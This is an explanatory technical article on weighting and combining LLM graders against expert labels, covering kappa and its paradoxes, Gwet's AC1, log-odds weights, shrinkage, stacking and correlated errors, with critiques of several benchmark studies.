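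Rare failures also make it hard to plan how many labels to buy. AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* shows that however many items two raters mark, some pattern of marks gives kappa a standard error of about 0.31 or more. In the worst patterns, almost every mark is the same, so kappa depends on a handful of answers even among thousands. The title overstates the problem, because a team that expects a failure rate of around 20% can rule these patterns out and plan as usual.

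### The kappa paradoxes and Gwet's AC1

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two puzzling properties of kappa in 1990. The first is that it can be very low even when the raters almost always agree. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. Both raters say yes for 118 people. One rater alone says no for five people, and the other alone says no for two others. They agree on 94.4% of cases, yet kappa is −0.02.

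Gwet finds this result counterintuitive because the raters seem highly reliable. But if the "no" cases are bad answers, the grader missed all five that the experts found. A score near zero is reasonable for a team that uses the grader to find bad answers.

The second paradox is that, at the same level of agreement, kappa can be higher when the two raters' overall fail rates differ than when they match. These three graders are each right on 50 of the 60 answers in the running example:

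| Grader | Bad answers missed, of 12 | Good answers failed, of 48 | Share it fails | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 0 | 10 | 37% | 0.60 |
| Matched | 5 | 5 | 20% | 0.48 |
| Lenient | 10 | 0 | 3% | 0.24 |

The matched grader fails exactly as many answers as the experts do, but the harsh grader has a higher kappa. This is reasonable because the harsh grader is better at separating good answers from bad ones. Its J is 0.79, compared with 0.48 for the matched grader and 0.17 for the lenient one. Critics such as Xie (2013) still treat the two paradoxes as reasons not to use kappa as a general measure of reliability.

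Gwet's proposed replacement for kappa, AC1, has the same form but calculates chance agreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average of the two raters' fail rates. Gwet reasons that raters can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that a guess between two options produces agreement half the time. Gwet estimates the share of guessed cases as 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the marks split evenly, and halves it to get chance agreement. AC1 is 0.94 for the 125 people and 0.80 for grader F, whose kappa is 0.61.

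Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2*p*(1 − *p*) is how often two unrelated raters with fail rate *p* would *disagree*, not an expected rate of agreement. At a fixed level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the fail rate moves away from 50%, while kappa falls. They also point out that when the two raters' marks are unrelated, kappa is 0 but AC1 can be positive or negative, and they warn against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1.

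Weighting graders by AC1 would reward them for passing everything, even though a grader that does so is useless. At a 5% failure rate, such a grader has an AC1 of 0.95, while the grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity has only 0.88. Even at the running example's 20% failure rate, the grader that passes everything scores 0.76, higher than grader D's 0.71.

Gwet justifies AC1 by assuming that every mark is either correct or a random guess, with pass and fail equally likely. Under that assumption, no grader passes everything, because half of its guesses would be fails. This may suit clinicians who guess when they are unsure, but it poorly describes a language model that consistently overlooks one kind of mistake.

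### Why kappa makes a poor weight

Even if the team had thousands of expert labels and could measure kappa almost exactly, it would be a poor basis for weights because, like raw agreement, it combines two error rates in one number. F has a kappa of 0.61 and the harsh grader in the table above has a kappa of 0.60, so they would get nearly the same weight. But the harsh grader is right on all 38 of the answers it passes and only 12 of the 22 it fails (55%), while F is right on 43 of the 46 it passes (93%) and 9 of the 14 it fails (64%). A good voting rule would give the harsh grader's passes more weight than F's and its fails less weight than F's, which is impossible with a single weight per grader.

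A consistently harsh grader also gets a lower kappa, although the team may be able to correct the harshness. Suppose the harsh grader scores each answer from 1 to 10 and fails anything below 7. It might still score every acceptable answer above every bad one, with all 12 bad answers below 5 and ten acceptable ones at 5 or 6. Lowering the cut-off from 7 to 5 would then raise the grader's kappa on these 60 answers from 0.60 to 1. Without this change, the low kappa would have led the team to give little weight to what could have been the team's best grader. The team needs fresh labels to check the result, though, because it used the existing ones to choose the new cut-off.

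Finally, the ranking of graders by kappa depends on the mix of answers, just as it does with raw agreement. Here are the kappas of A, B and C at three failure rates, assuming that the sensitivities and specificities measured on the 60 answers are their true ones:

| True failure rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

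B is the best of the three graders when half the answers are bad but the worst when only 5% are, because it fails about 10% of good answers. If the developers improve the chatbot until only 5% of its answers are bad, kappa weights from the original sample will still favour B over C, although kappa computed on the new answers would favour C. The correction for chance doesn't make scores comparable between datasets here, although it was meant to.

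### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest comparison of raw agreement and kappa for automated graders, collecting about 541,000 judgements from 21 models from nine providers on three benchmarks. In each benchmark, a grader compares two responses and picks the better one. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with expert preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response.

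On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, although it agreed with the experts 85% of the time. The average gap was 39 points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it on MT-Bench. Experts there could choose either response or declare a tie, and the researchers put chance agreement at about one third. At that rate, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, well above the roughly 0.4 to 0.5 they found. They probably left out the experts' ties when computing raw agreement but kept them when computing kappa. With ties included, a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement. Much of the gap would then come from how the graders handle ties, which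 is a real weakness but a separate problem from chance agreement. On RewardBench, which has no ties and about 50% chance agreement, the gap is close to what the chance correction would produce.

The rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (14 according to the paper's abstract). Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near the top throughout, though Opus was fourth on RewardBench.

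Some of this movement is noise. Thirteen of the 21 graders had MT-Bench kappas between 0.430 and 0.465, and the standard error of each is about 0.015 even with 2,391 comparisons, so their order within that band means little. But noise can't explain the gap between Llama and Opus on JudgeBench, where their kappas were 0.28 and 0.88, after differing by only 0.02 on MT-Bench. MT-Bench measures whether a grader shares people's preferences, and JudgeBench measures whether it can recognise a correct answer. A team should take weights from a public benchmark only if it tests the same skill as the team's own task.

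Norman and colleagues also found that a grader can be very consistent and still biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time it saw the same MT-Bench comparisons, with a reliability of 0.99, but it changed its verdict on 19% of the comparisons when the researchers swapped the two responses. Rerunning a grader therefore reveals random variation, but not errors it makes every time.

### Reporting the table and two error rates

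Norman and colleagues recommend making kappa, or a similar chance-corrected measure, the headline figure. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ask for more in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, which examines how 24 papers reported agreement and provides an 11-point checklist. The most useful item for the running example is to publish the two-by-two table, or at least precision (the share of a grader's fails that the experts also fail) and sensitivity. Readers can calculate every other measure from the table's four numbers.

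For pass/fail marks, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all identical, so reporting several of them doesn't show that a result is robust. Kappa equals this shared value only when the grader and the experts fail the same share of answers, and is otherwise closer to zero. For grader F, which fails 14 answers to the experts' 12, both values round to 0.61. For the harsh grader, which fails 22, the correlation is 0.66 and kappa is 0.60. A gap between the two values is a sign that the fail rates differ, but it doesn't show whether the grader is too harsh or too lenient.

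The checklist also covers graders that can answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch work through 100 judgements in which the human, the grader or both sometimes gave that answer. Dropping those cases leaves 70 judgements and a kappa of 0.42. Counting "cannot assess" as a fail gives 0.39, and treating it as a third category gives 0.37. Raw agreement varies more, from 71% to 60%. If one grader in a panel often answers "cannot assess", dropping those cases scores it only on the answers it marked, which may be the easy ones. The checklist therefore includes reporting the share of "cannot assess" cases alongside the score.

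For weighting, sensitivity and specificity are the most useful figures to take from the table. They don't change with the failure rate as long as the bad answers stay equally hard to spot, and the good ones equally easy to clear. They are also simple proportions, for which statisticians have intervals that work in small samples. Anglin recommends several, including the Wilson interval. If a grader is right on a share *p* of *n* answers, and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

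(*np* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*np*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²).

Wilson's method is roughly like adding two right marks and two wrong ones to the data, which pulls the estimate towards 50%, especially when the sample is small. F caught nine of the 12 bad answers, the same number as A, so the interval for its sensitivity is also 47% to 91%. It passed 43 of the 48 good answers, so its specificity is 90%, with an interval of 78% to 95%. The textbook formula (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) would put F's sensitivity between 51% and 99%. For a grader that caught all 12 bad answers, it would give an interval of 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 76% to 100%.

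In Anglin's simulations, the textbook interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 50 cases and the true share was high. In some conditions, it did so 60% of the time or less. The basic bootstrap was also unreliable, but adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling largely fixed it.

Anglin also calculates how many cases are needed for a given precision. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within ten percentage points, a team needs around 40 answers that the experts failed. Finding that many in a random sample means labelling about 200 answers if 20% fail, or 800 if 5% fail. Estimating sensitivity to within five points takes about 145 failed answers, which means labelling about 725 at a 20% failure rate.

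## Turning measured agreement into weights

If the graders' errors are conditionally independent, sensitivity and specificity lead directly to the best voting rule. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is bad are the odds before anyone votes, multiplied by one factor per vote. A fail vote multiplies them by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is how many times more often the grader fails a bad answer than a good one. A pass vote multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. Natural logarithms turn the product into a sum:

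log-odds that the answer is bad = log(failure rate / (1 − failure rate)) + sum of the weights of the votes.

The panel fails the answer if the total is above zero. No other rule for combining the same votes makes fewer mistakes on average.

Grader F, for example, caught nine of the 12 bad answers and wrongly failed five of the 48 good ones. Its fail vote has a weight of log(0.75 / 0.104) = +1.97, and its pass vote log(0.25 / 0.896) = −1.28. At a 20% failure rate, the starting term is −1.39. If F is the only grader, a fail brings the total to 0.59, which is a 64% chance that the answer is bad. That matches the table, where nine of F's 14 fails were correct.

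When a grader makes errors at the same rate on good and bad answers, its two weights have the same size, log(accuracy / error rate), called the log-odds weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that this weight is optimal for independent voters whose accuracy is known. If half the answers are bad, the starting term is zero and the rule becomes an ordinary weighted vote.

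The five graders in the running example get these weights:

| Grader | Log-odds weight from agreement | Weight of a fail vote | Weight of a pass vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.64 | +3.58 | −1.37 |
| B | 2.20 | +2.17 | −2.37 |
| C | 2.20 | +2.77 | −1.06 |
| D | 1.39 | +1.39 | −0.56 |
| E | 1.73 | +1.95 | −0.79 |

B and C have the same log-odds weight, but a pass from B should count more than twice as much as a pass from C.

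A simple vote with the weights in the second column always gives the same result as a plain majority, because even the two heaviest graders, A and B, have a combined weight of only 4.84, against 5.32 for the other three. Using separate weights for fails and passes changes some results. With the starting term of −1.39, an answer still fails if any three graders fail it, but it also fails if only A and B, A and C, B and C, or A and E fail it. If the measured error rates were the true ones and the errors were conditionally independent, this would raise the panel's sensitivity from 83% to 92%, lower its specificity from 99.7% to 99.0%, and raise its overall accuracy from 96.3% to 97.6%.

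This gain depends on very small counts. A's fail vote has a large weight because A failed only one of the 48 good answers. With two such errors, the weight would be 2.89, and A and E could no longer fail an answer together. With none, the weight would be infinite, and A could fail any answer alone. The Wilson interval for one error in 48 runs from 0.4% to 10.9%, so even if the team knew A's sensitivity exactly, the weight of its fail vote could be anywhere from 1.9 to 5.3.

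### Kappa weights compared with log-odds weights

A team might instead make each weight proportional to kappa. On balanced data, a grader with equal error rates on both classes has a kappa of 2 × accuracy − 1, so accuracies of 90% and 80% give kappas of 0.8 and 0.6. The better grader then gets 1.33 times the other's weight, compared with 1.59 times under log-odds weights.

For graders only slightly better than chance, log-odds weights and kappa weights have nearly the same ratios. They diverge for very accurate graders. Suppose a grader that is right on 99% of answers disagrees with two that are each right on 90%. Its log-odds weight is 4.60 and theirs add up to 4.39, so it outvotes them. With kappa weights, they outvote it by 1.60 to 0.98. Siding with the 99% grader is the better choice, but it is right in only 55% of such disagreements, so siding with the other two reduces accuracy only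 slightly.

### What weights can gain and lose

Suppose half the answers are bad, and five graders with independent errors are right on 90%, 80%, 80%, 70% and 70% of both good and bad answers. A vote with equal weights is right 93.0% of the time, compared with 94.0% for ideal weights.

The gain is small because the two rules rarely disagree. They differ only when the 90% grader and one of the 80% graders are on one side and the remaining three are on the other. This happens on about 4% of answers, and the weighted vote is right on 62% of those. Across 5,000 answers, ideal weights give about 51 more correct marks.

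Bad weights can do more damage. If the 90% grader and one of the 70% graders swap weights, the panel's accuracy falls to 87.6%, which is worse than using the 90% grader alone. A team is unlikely to misrank two graders whose accuracies differ this much. If it breaks ties at random, the chance that it ranks a given 70% grader above the 90% one is about 0.2% with 60 labels and 5% with 20.

Graders closer in accuracy are easier to misrank. With 60 labels, each of the 80% graders has about a 6% chance of ranking above the 90% grader. Swapping the weights of an 80% grader and the 90% grader gives an accuracy of 92.3%, slightly worse than equal votes.

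Equally good graders will also look unequal. If five graders are each right on 80% of answers and their errors are independent, the gap between the highest and lowest scores on 60 labels will average 12 percentage points. In the running example, the gap between A and D is 13 points. If all five graders had the same true accuracy of 88%, differences at least as large as those in the table would still occur about one time in five. (If the graders tend to be wrong on the same answers, chance produces smaller gaps, and the differences are better evidence.)

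Weights based on such chance differences are often harmless. If the five equal graders happen to score 86%, 83%, 80%, 77% and 74%, no two of them can outvote the other three, so the weighted vote is still a majority vote. A wider spread reduces accuracy. For example, giving five 80% graders the ideal weights for the unequal panel above would lower their combined accuracy from 94.2% to 91.1%.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

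Robyn Dawes studied this problem in psychology in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which compared ways of combining several predictors, such as test scores and past grades, to forecast an outcome such as success at university. Putting the predictors on a common scale and adding them up often worked about as well on new cases as weights fitted by regression, and sometimes better. Choosing sensible predictors and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the forecast mattered most. For a panel of graders, this means checking that each grader is clearly better than chance and then counting their votes equally.

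Economists call a similar finding the forecast combination puzzle. They have had formulas for the best weights for combining forecasts since the 1960s, but a simple average has repeatedly matched or beaten the weighted one. The usual explanation is that the formulas need the size of each forecaster's errors, and estimating those sizes from limited data adds more error than the better weights remove.

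Suppose two graders give numerical scores with independent, normally distributed errors, and the second grader's error variance is 1.2 times the first's. The ideal weights are 55% and 45%, but they reduce the variance of the combined score by less than 1% compared with a simple average. It would take roughly 120 expert labels for estimated weights to beat equal ones on average. If the second grader's variance is 1.5 times the first's, roughly 25 labels are enough. Equal weights are therefore a good choice for graders of similar quality, but a poor one when some are much worse than others.

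### Shrinking the weights towards each other

The team can compromise between equal weights and fully estimated ones by shrinking each estimate towards a common value, and shrinking it more when there are fewer labels. For accuracies, the usual tool is a Beta prior, which works like adding imaginary labels to the real ones.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses a mild version that adds one right mark and one wrong mark to each grader's record, so the weight becomes log((right + 1) / (wrong + 1)). This mainly prevents infinite weights. With 20 labels, a grader whose true accuracy is 90% has a 12% chance of a perfect score, which would otherwise let it outvote all the other graders combined. With the added marks, a perfect score gives a weight of log(21), or about 3.04.

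The same method works for separate fail and pass weights. Adding one right and one wrong mark to each grader's record on bad answers, and the same on good answers, lowers the weight of A's fail vote from 3.58 to 2.88. A and E together can then no longer fail an answer without another grader, but any two of A, B and C still can. Those three pairs are less sensitive to small changes in the data, so the team has more reason to trust them.

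Two imaginary marks barely change the ranking of the graders or the spread between them. To reduce differences due to chance, the team can shrink each grader's accuracy towards the panel's average, 87.7% in the running example. The scores vary slightly more than sampling error alone would produce, which suggests that the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about three points. This corresponds to a prior equivalent to about 116 imaginary labels, 87.7% of them right. Combined with 60 real labels, the prior moves each grader's accuracy about two-thirds of the way to the average. A's weight falls from 2.64 to 2.15, and D's rises from 1.39 to 1.74.

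An estimate of the prior's size from only five scores is very rough and assumes that the graders' errors are independent. But any prior of around 100 labels would have a similar effect here. As more expert labels arrive, they outweigh the prior.

### Stacking and its appetite for labels

Log-odds weights are calculated separately for each grader. Stacking fits one model that predicts the expert label from all the graders' votes. For pass/fail marks, this is usually logistic regression, which gives each grader a coefficient and adds them up as the Bayes formula above does. If errors are conditionally independent and labels are plentiful, the two methods agree. A's coefficient would then be 4.95, the difference between the weights of its fail and pass votes.

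Stacking helps when graders' errors overlap, because it can give two near-identical graders one share of the weight between them. But it needs more data. For five graders it must estimate six numbers, and the calibration set contains only 12 fails. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per coefficient, so 12 fails would be enough for only one coefficient. If some combination of the votes separates all 12 bad answers from the 48 good ones, the best-fitting coefficients are infinite.

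Regularisation limits this by penalising large coefficients. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares. This pulls every coefficient towards zero, where the model would ignore the graders. Pulling the coefficients towards a common value makes more sense for a panel. The team can give the model the number of fail votes as one unpenalised input, and penalise each grader's departure from the common weight. As the penalty increases, the result moves from ordinary stacking to an equal vote with a fitted threshold.

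When a grader agrees poorly with experts, it is sometimes better to translate its labels than to lower its weight. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) used ridge regression to map a single grader's labels onto human ones, with up to 100 labelled examples per task. In one medical task, three models often chose "non-serious" where a nurse chose "not medical". Translating the labels raised the models' agreement with the nurse from 6–11% to 68–80%.

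Across 29 tasks, agreement rose by an average of 142%, but a few extreme cases dominate that figure. Llama 3's average gain was 167%, and about 104 percentage points of that came from a single task, rating the fluency of summaries, where agreement rose from 2.6% to 80%. The other two models also ended at about 80% on that task, which would happen if the translation turned nearly every label into the one that people used most. That agreement would be as uninformative as that of a grader that passes everything, so a team should compare any translated grader with one that always gives the same answer before giving it weight.

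Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a more detailed correction that also uses features of the answer, such as its length. This can help if a grader is too lenient towards long answers, but each feature adds another coefficient to estimate from the same labels.

### Seven graders on four benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues tested how complex a rule for combining graders can be when the labels for fitting it are limited. The seven graders were DeepSeek V4 Flash and six small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. On RewardBench, LLMBar and Arena100K, the graders chose the better of two responses, and on SummEval they scored a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

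The most flexible rule they tested was a joint table, which estimates a separate result for every pattern of votes. Five pass/fail graders can produce 32 patterns, so the team's 60 labels would average fewer than two per pattern. Seven graders choosing between "A", "B" and "tie" can produce 2,187. A joint table can learn any relationship between the votes and the truth, but it has no data for patterns that are missing from the labeled items. On LLMBar with 20 labels, about 10% of test items had such a pattern, even though the selected tables used only 2.4 graders on average.

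The researchers compared this with simpler rules, including an equal average, log-odds weights, and ridge and logistic stacking. They varied the number of labels used for fitting from 20 to 800, which gave 20 combinations of dataset and label count, and repeated each comparison on 30 random splits. They measured the mean squared error of the predicted probability or score. On the three datasets with paired responses, always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25.

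The simpler family had the lower error in 16 of the 20 combinations, and in 11 of them the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. None of the joint table's four wins was clear. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 30 splits reuse the same items. The right-hand columns of this table show the errors of four simple rules at each dataset's largest budget:

| Dataset | Simpler family ahead | Clearly ahead | Equal average | Log-odds weights | Ridge stacking | Logistic stacking |
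|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 5 of 5 budgets | 4 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| LLMBar | 5 of 5 budgets | 4 | 0.245 | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.181 |
| SummEval | 5 of 6 budgets | 3 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Arena100K | 1 of 4 budgets | 0 | 0.231 | 0.229 | 0.231 | 0.228 |

On three of the datasets, the equal average did about as well as learned weights. On LLMBar, it was barely better than always predicting 50%, while log-odds weights closed most of the gap between the equal average and stacking. LLMBar includes pairs designed to mislead graders, and some models do worse than chance on it. Li measured Mistral 7B's accuracy at 45%. An equal vote gives such a grader the same weight as the best one. Sixty labels are usually enough to tell a 45% grader from an 80% one, so the team can remove the worst graders even if it can't rank the rest.

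The "simpler" methods here can still require many labels, since they include fitted stacking models. Each budget also excludes another 200 to 600 labels that the researchers used to order the graders and choose among the fitted rules, so a team with 60 labels in total is in a very different position.

In a separate test closer to the team's situation, Zhu and colleagues used only 16 or 64 labels for all the fitting and choosing. One approach fixed the method in advance, using log-odds weights for paired responses and ridge stacking for scores. The other used cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on some labels and testing on the rest) to choose the graders and the combination rule. With 64 labels, the fixed method had the lower error on all four datasets, for example 0.025 against 0.032 on RewardBench. With 16 labels, both approaches had errors above 0.25 on LLMBar and Arena100K, so predicting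 50% every time would have been better.

With 60 labels, the team should choose its weighting rule before looking at the results. Two reasonable choices are an equal vote that excludes graders near chance and log-odds weights shrunk towards the panel's average. Trying both and keeping the one that scored better would use up labels and overstate that rule's accuracy.

### When a joint table is worth its labels

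A weighted vote can't represent every useful relationship between graders' marks and answer quality. Suppose one grader marks whether a chatbot refused a request, and another marks whether the request was harmful. Refusing a harmless request and complying with a harmful one are both bad, so an answer is bad when exactly one grader marks yes. If harmful requests and refusals are equally common, each mark alone may be uninformative about quality. No pair of weights can combine the two marks correctly, but a table with an entry for each of the four possible patterns can.

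Zhu and colleagues built an extreme version from artificial data, in which the true label depended on whether the number of yes votes from six graders was odd or even. The joint table outperformed the other methods at every budget. With 16 labels for fitting, 77% of test items had a vote pattern that was missing from the fitting data, and the table's mean squared error was 0.224. By 512 labels, the fitting data included every pattern, and the error had fallen to 0.061.

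The table's lead over the simpler rules peaked at 0.123 with 256 labels and shrank to 0.010 with 2,048. This is hard to explain, because more labels shouldn't help a weighted vote distinguish odd from even. The result still shows that a table can learn a pattern that a weighted vote misses, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

The researchers found little sign of such interactions in the four real benchmarks. Adding the products of pairs of votes to the stacking models either had no effect or made their predictions slightly worse. A team that designs its graders to check different things, as in the refusal example, has more reason to expect interactions. Such a team can often write the rule by hand and then needs labels only to check it.

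### The case for keeping weak graders

Li argues against the common practice of keeping only the most accurate graders. The theoretical part of the argument is sound, because a team that knows how reliable each grader is can always give an extra grader no weight, so adding one can't make the best possible prediction worse. In the earlier example, dropping the two 70% graders lowers the accuracy of the ideal vote from 94.0% to 92.8%. A grader adds nothing only if it is right exactly 50% of the time. One that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because its log-odds weight is negative, which reverses its vote.

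But the theorem assumes the team knows the reliabilities, and 60 labels can't reliably show whether a weak grader's accuracy is above or below 50%. A grader with a true accuracy of 55% has about an 18% chance of scoring below 50%, and the rule would then count each of its votes as a vote for the opposite answer. With so few labels, it is safer to set negative weights to zero.

Li also tested the idea on four benchmarks, with panels of 38 to 174 graders. Li used half of each dataset to fit the weights and a recalibration curve, which turns each combined prediction into a more accurate probability, and the other half for testing. Before recalibration, keeping only the best few graders often gave better results than using the full panel. After recalibration, the full panel had a lower prediction error than the best three or five graders on all four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, its error (the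 average negative log of the probability given to the correct answer) was 0.006, against 0.013 for the best five.

The JudgeBench figures are a serious warning sign about these results. A majority vote of the 38 graders was right on 70.4% of pairs, but the reported accuracy after recalibration was 100%. Recalibration can't normally do this. It uses only the share of graders that voted each way, so it has to treat every 20–18 split in the same direction identically, although the majority is right in some of those cases and wrong in others.

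The result makes sense if nearly all the true labels had the same value. This could happen if the data recorded whether each grader was right, instead of which response it chose. The "true" answer would then always be "right", and a curve that pushed every prediction towards "right" would score perfectly. Li describes each added grader's verdict as "scored as correct" when it matches the true answer, which fits this explanation.

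The stacking results suggest the same thing. Stacking had an error of 0.001 on all four benchmarks, the lowest possible once Li had limited the predictions to between 0.001 and 0.999. Li attributes this to stacking memorising the labels it was fitted on, but that wouldn't normally produce near-perfect predictions on a separate test set. Stacking could get this score if it had learned to give the same answer every time and that answer was always correct.

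The results for Platt scaling, a recalibration method based on logistic regression, are a weaker clue. In one test, its error stayed exactly the same on every benchmark as the number of labels rose from 20 to 150. Standard logistic regression software can't fit data with only one class, so the code may have returned the original predictions. But in another test, Platt scaling changed the predictions on three of the benchmarks.

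The paper doesn't say that the labels had only one value, so this is an inference from its tables. Checking the label column in the code would settle it. If it is right, the recalibrated results mostly measure how quickly each method learned to give a constant answer. They would not show whether to keep weak graders, and Li's finding that about 30 labels are enough for recalibration would be unsupported. A team can avoid the problem by recording which response each grader chose, randomising the order of the responses, and checking how well a constant answer scores.

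The accuracies before recalibration don't have this problem, because majority votes and log-odds weights treat the two answers symmetrically. Weighting the graders beat equal votes on both benchmarks, and dropping most of the graders raised accuracy further. On JudgeBench, the majority vote was right on 70.4% of pairs, log-odds weights on 73.9%, and the best three graders, combined with similar weights, on 80.3%. On RewardBench, the figures were 90.2%, 93.6% and 95.7%.

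That is the opposite of what the theorem predicts for independent graders. Sampling error in the weights is unlikely to explain it, since Li fitted them on about 175 labels for JudgeBench and 1,500 for RewardBench. If 38 graders made independent errors and were each right only 60% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 89% of the time. The 38 graders on JudgeBench fell far short of this, probably because many of them were wrong on the same pairs.

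## Graders that make the same mistakes

Log-odds weights depend only on how well each grader agrees with the experts. A copy of a grader agrees equally well, so it gets the same weight even though its vote adds no information. Suppose the team adds a second version of grader E that has a slightly reworded prompt but always gives the same marks. A has a weight of 2.64 and E has 1.73, so A outvotes a single E. If their errors are independent, this is the better choice, because A is right in 71% of their disagreements. But the two copies of E have a combined weight of 3.47, so they outvote A whenever they disagree with it.

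Individual scores can't reveal this problem, so the team has to look at which answers its graders get wrong together.

### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

For each grader, the team can write down a 1 for every labeled answer it marks wrongly and a 0 for every one it marks correctly. The error correlation of two graders is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their lists. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects it to shared errors. If the graders are wrong on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the answers and their error correlation is ρ,

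share both get wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two graders that are each wrong on 20% of answers are both wrong on 4% if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, about 10% if ρ is 0.39, and 20% if ρ is 1.

The effective number of votes turns the average correlation into a panel size. Averaging *k* independent errors of equal variance divides the variance by *k*. When the errors are correlated, the variance falls by a smaller factor:

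effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × mean error correlation).

Nine graders with a mean error correlation of 0.391 have 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more graders with the same average correlation cannot raise this above 1 / 0.391 = 2.56.

### Nine graders with about two effective votes

Those figures come from Kohli, who tested nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the four datasets test language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the grader decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Kohli used 1,000 items from each, with every item labelled by 100 people, and took the most common label as correct. The fourth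 dataset was 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy-weighted vote | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene model | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Inverse-correlation weights | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
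| Best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent graders | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The Dawid–Skene model estimates each grader's error rates from the votes alone. The last row shows Kohli's simulated majority-vote accuracy for graders with the same error rates but independent errors.

All nine graders gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the graders' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Some of the items the graders missed were also hard for people. Of the 51 items that every grader got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine graders had only 2.67 effective independent votes.

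Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature all left the figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the graders to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Choosing one grader per family didn't help either. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, compared with an average of 2.09 for any seven of the nine graders. Pairs from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

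Gorbett and colleagues also found little benefit from mixing model families. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 15 open models to tell true claims from false ones. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

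Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated errors. The results for accuracy weights are weak evidence for this because, as in the running example, those weights are too similar to change the outcome of many votes. On MNLI, the four most accurate graders have a combined weight of 2.78, and the other five have 3.30. The similarity of the weights probably explains why the accuracy-weighted and majority votes scored the same on AlphaNLI and RewardBench.

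The results for the best single grader also count against Kohli's conclusion, since giving one grader all the weight is itself a weighting scheme. That grader closed 46% of the gap between a majority vote and the simulated independent panel on SNLI, and 41% on RewardBench.

### Can a team find the best single grader?

Kohli used all 1,000 labels to identify the best grader on each dataset. On RewardBench, that grader beat the panel by 2.8 percentage points, or less than two answers in 60. By a rough calculation that assumes every pair of graders has the same error correlation, a team with 60 MNLI labels would pick the best grader there, Qwen3-32B, only about a third of the time. On average, the grader it picked would be right on about 69% of items, compared with 72.0% for an equal vote.

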